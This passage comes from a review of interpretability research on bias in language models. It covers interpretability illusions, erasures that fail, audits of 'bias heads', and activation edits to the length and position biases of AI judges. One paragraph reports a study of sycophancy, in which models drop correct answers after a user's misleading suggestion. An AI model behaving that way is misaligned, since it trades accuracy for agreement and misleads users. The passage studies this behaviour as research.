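Makelov and colleagues described this effect for swaps between two inputs and called it an interpretability illusion. They also found it in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, where the correct completion was "Mary". They then searched one component of layer 8 for a direction that affects the completion. Swapping along that direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but swapping the component's entire activation, which includes that direction, made the preference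 8 per cent stronger.

When they removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot receive, its effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream, the running total of all layers' outputs, kept most of its effect in the same test, which fell from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. An effect above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. They also argue that edits to facts can work through such a normally inactive pathway, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not found them.

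Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They rejected the word "illusion" and regarded the effect as an ordinary fact about how networks spread information over many units. They also showed that the check gives a wrong result in the tiny network. Removing the part of h3's direction that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping an input of 5 into an input of 1 along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so even the genuine direction seems to fail.

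The swap gives 1.8 if the shortened vector is left at its reduced length, and 5 if it is rescaled to length 1. But with rescaling, the suspect direction v also gives 5, because both directions become (0, 2, 1)/√5 once the ineffective part is removed. So the check cannot single out h3 in this network, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They would call that a failure to find anything, since their own searches often reach about 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this task, so a component that shifts half the preference still matters.

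Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component does not depend on the disputed check. If changing a direction has a large effect but changing the whole activation that contains it has none, either the edit has opened an unusual route through the model or the component contains two effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues treat these as two descriptions of the same thing. Such cancellation may also explain why averaging the race subspace widened Llama's hiring gaps.

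In the tiny network, directions computed from group averages avoid this problem. Inputs differ along (1, 0, 1), which has no h2 component, so erasing the difference in means cannot activate h2.

### When the bias survives

A failed erasure is just as hard to interpret. The deletion may come after the model has already used the information, as may have happened when Ravfogel and colleagues edited the last layer of occupation classifiers. In the test with hidden words, erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer reduced performance by at most about a point more than random deletion did, but Elazar and colleagues found that the middle layers mattered more.

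Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. Elazar and colleagues erased basic part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers. When BERT could see the word, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The erasure had removed only linear information, and later layers could turn what remained back into a form that a linear probe can read. Later layers did not always recover the information. When the word was hidden, erasure at the second layer left later probes at 33 to 42 per cent accuracy, not far above the 32 per cent from always guessing the most common class.

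*Self-repair* is a related problem. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found backup components that are normally inactive but become active when a researcher switches off an earlier component. The model's behaviour then changes little, even though the earlier component normally produces it. Editing every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did, makes both rebuilding and self-repair less likely to hide an effect.

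*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) reports a deletion that stopped probes from detecting stereotypes but had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. D'Souza trained the probes on the attention activations of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B to tell stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones. They were right 73 and 80 per cent of the time. Removing about 400 of the most influential neurons reduced the probes' accuracy to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

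D'Souza then switched off the most influential neurons while the models ran. On StereoSet, this reduced how often Llama preferred the stereotyped sentence from 58.22 to 57.68 per cent of cases, and how often GPT-2 did from 55.97 to 55.85 per cent. Switching off single neurons had equally small effects, and in 41 to 51 per cent of cases it made the stereotype more likely.

D'Souza suggests that many neurons carry the stereotype redundantly, and that attention heads can retrieve it from the input. This is plausible but untested. A simpler possibility is that the probes learned mainly which words appear in stereotyped sentences. The probes were applied to complete sentences, including the word that makes them stereotyped, such as "dirty" instead of "clean". In GPT-2, a probe on the initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, was also right 73 per cent of the time. If this explanation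 is correct, the neurons the probes relied on would have little to do with how the model predicts the next word.

Matched pairs help narrow down why an erasure failed. If changing the name still changes the decision after the edit, the model has kept some trace of the name, or the edit missed the relevant direction. If the name no longer affects the decision but the group gap remains, as after deleting h1 in the worked example, the cause is something else that differs between the groups, such as a proxy.

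### An audit of "bias heads"

Some debiasing methods switch off whole attention heads. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audits one that asks a model questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women?" An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. The method then switches off the heads that score highly for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

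The original description did not fully specify the scoring formula, so Alam tried two versions of it on two models. For one version per model, Alam also switched off ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Model and version | Unfair answers before | After | Range for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first version | 76.2% | 77.5% | 64.1–100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, second version | 76.2% | 87.3% | not tested |
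| Llama-3.1-8B, first version | 70.8% | 79.5% | 60.3–88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second version | 70.8% | 58.2% | not tested |

Unfairness fell only in the last row, which Alam excluded because 31 per cent of the model's answers had become impossible to classify. The results for both sets with a matched comparison were well inside the range produced by random sets. That range is so wide that comparison with a single random set, the usual control in such work, could make almost any result look good or bad.

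The experiment could detect some effects. Alam also chose heads that scored highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. In the first versions, switching these off turned 21 refusals into choices and no choices into refusals.

In Qwen, the scores had a correlation of −0.95 with a similar set of scores based only on answer length, and several other checks also suggested that they measured length. Alam tested this by asking the same questions with instructions to answer at length or in one short sentence. Among the short answers, length explained only 1 per cent of the variation in the scores. The choice of prompt explained 64 per cent of the variation across all answers.

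Among the short answers, the "unfair" label also coincided with the presence of a group word in 59 of 60 cases. This is partly by definition, since an answer counts as unfair only if it names one of the groups. But nearly all the short refusals also avoided group words, using phrases such as "not determined by gender". So the scores cannot distinguish a head that contributes to prejudice from one that helps the model write "men" or "women".

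Alam chose the heads using only 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original work, and ran compressed versions of the models, so a larger test might find an effect. The prompt had a far larger effect than the heads. In a separate test with Qwen, removing an instruction to play a biased character cut unfair answers from 96.7 to 18.0 per cent.

### Length and position in AI judges

Editing has worked better on the biases of AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. They often prefer an answer because it is longer or comes first. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited the activations of 41 judges. Projecting out a length direction moved the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, leaving a slight bias in the opposite direction. Switching off selected attention heads reduced position bias by 33 to 54 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for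 random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced position bias by 51 per cent on others.

Position and length biases may be easier to edit because researchers can manipulate or measure their causes exactly. They can swap the order of two answers without changing a word, and they can count an answer's length, without relying on a contestable label such as "unfair". Unlike a name, an answer's position or length doesn't also suggest social class.

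Even so, removing the length direction did not make the judges agree with people more often. Mukherjee and Sitaram also distinguish between showing that a probe can decode information, that editing it changes the verdict, and that the judge used it to reach its own verdict. They claim to have shown only the first two. A common method for identifying influential components was also unreliable, because it counts only their direct contribution to the output, and 82 per cent of the biasing effect was indirect. The method's ranking had a correlation of just 0.31 with the effect of removing each component.

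In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant notes to answers, such as a claim that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful, and computed directions from the resulting changes in activations. Adding a direction reproduced the biased scores on unaltered answers, and subtracting it restored the original scores on altered ones. Random directions of the same length had roughly a tenth of the effect. They conclude that the directions are sufficient to control the bias, but do not conclude that the notes normally affect the score through them.

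A direction can also predict biased behaviour but be of limited use for correcting it. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, studied models that abandon a correct answer after a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong suggestion. On new datasets, their directions predicted whether a model would give in, with an average AUC between 0.69 and 0.82 for each of five models. But subtracting the directions, at a strength that preserved at least 90 per cent of the correct answers, recovered only 7 to 20 per cent of the correct answers that the models had abandoned. Subtracting random directions recovered less than 5 per cent.

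### Predicting what an edit will do

Researchers can test their understanding of a bias more rigorously by predicting results they have not yet measured. A good account of a hiring bias would predict which group a new prompt will favour, in which contexts a gap will appear, and when an edit will fail.

Partial successes exist for each of these. Xu and colleagues used their directions to predict which altered answers a judge would mark down on three benchmarks not used for training. The AUC was 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for predictions from the text. This is a prediction about context, but it concerns irrelevant notes rather than race or gender.

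He and colleagues came closest to predicting the direction of an edit's effect and whether the edit would fail. Their formula predicts which group LEACE will penalise, and their chest X-ray results fitted it. The formula needs only the proportions in each group and how strongly the classifier separates the cases, so a researcher can apply it before making the edit.

A failed prediction can also show that an explanation of a bias is wrong. Before running the experiment with long and short answers, Alam wrote down four consequences that should follow if the heads tracked length. Two of them failed, which showed that the length explanation was wrong even though every earlier correlation had supported it. Predictions based on behaviour alone can mislead in a similar way. Gupta and colleagues found that giving in to a user's suggestion and sticking to a wrong answer placed in the model's own earlier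 turn had different directions in the models' activations, although the two behaviours look like the same weakness. In Llama the two directions were partly opposed, so subtracting one could strengthen the other.

Researchers cannot yet make such predictions reliably for hiring. Even after the résumé edit succeeded, one of its developers had no strong guess about why stricter selection widened the race gap in commercial models.
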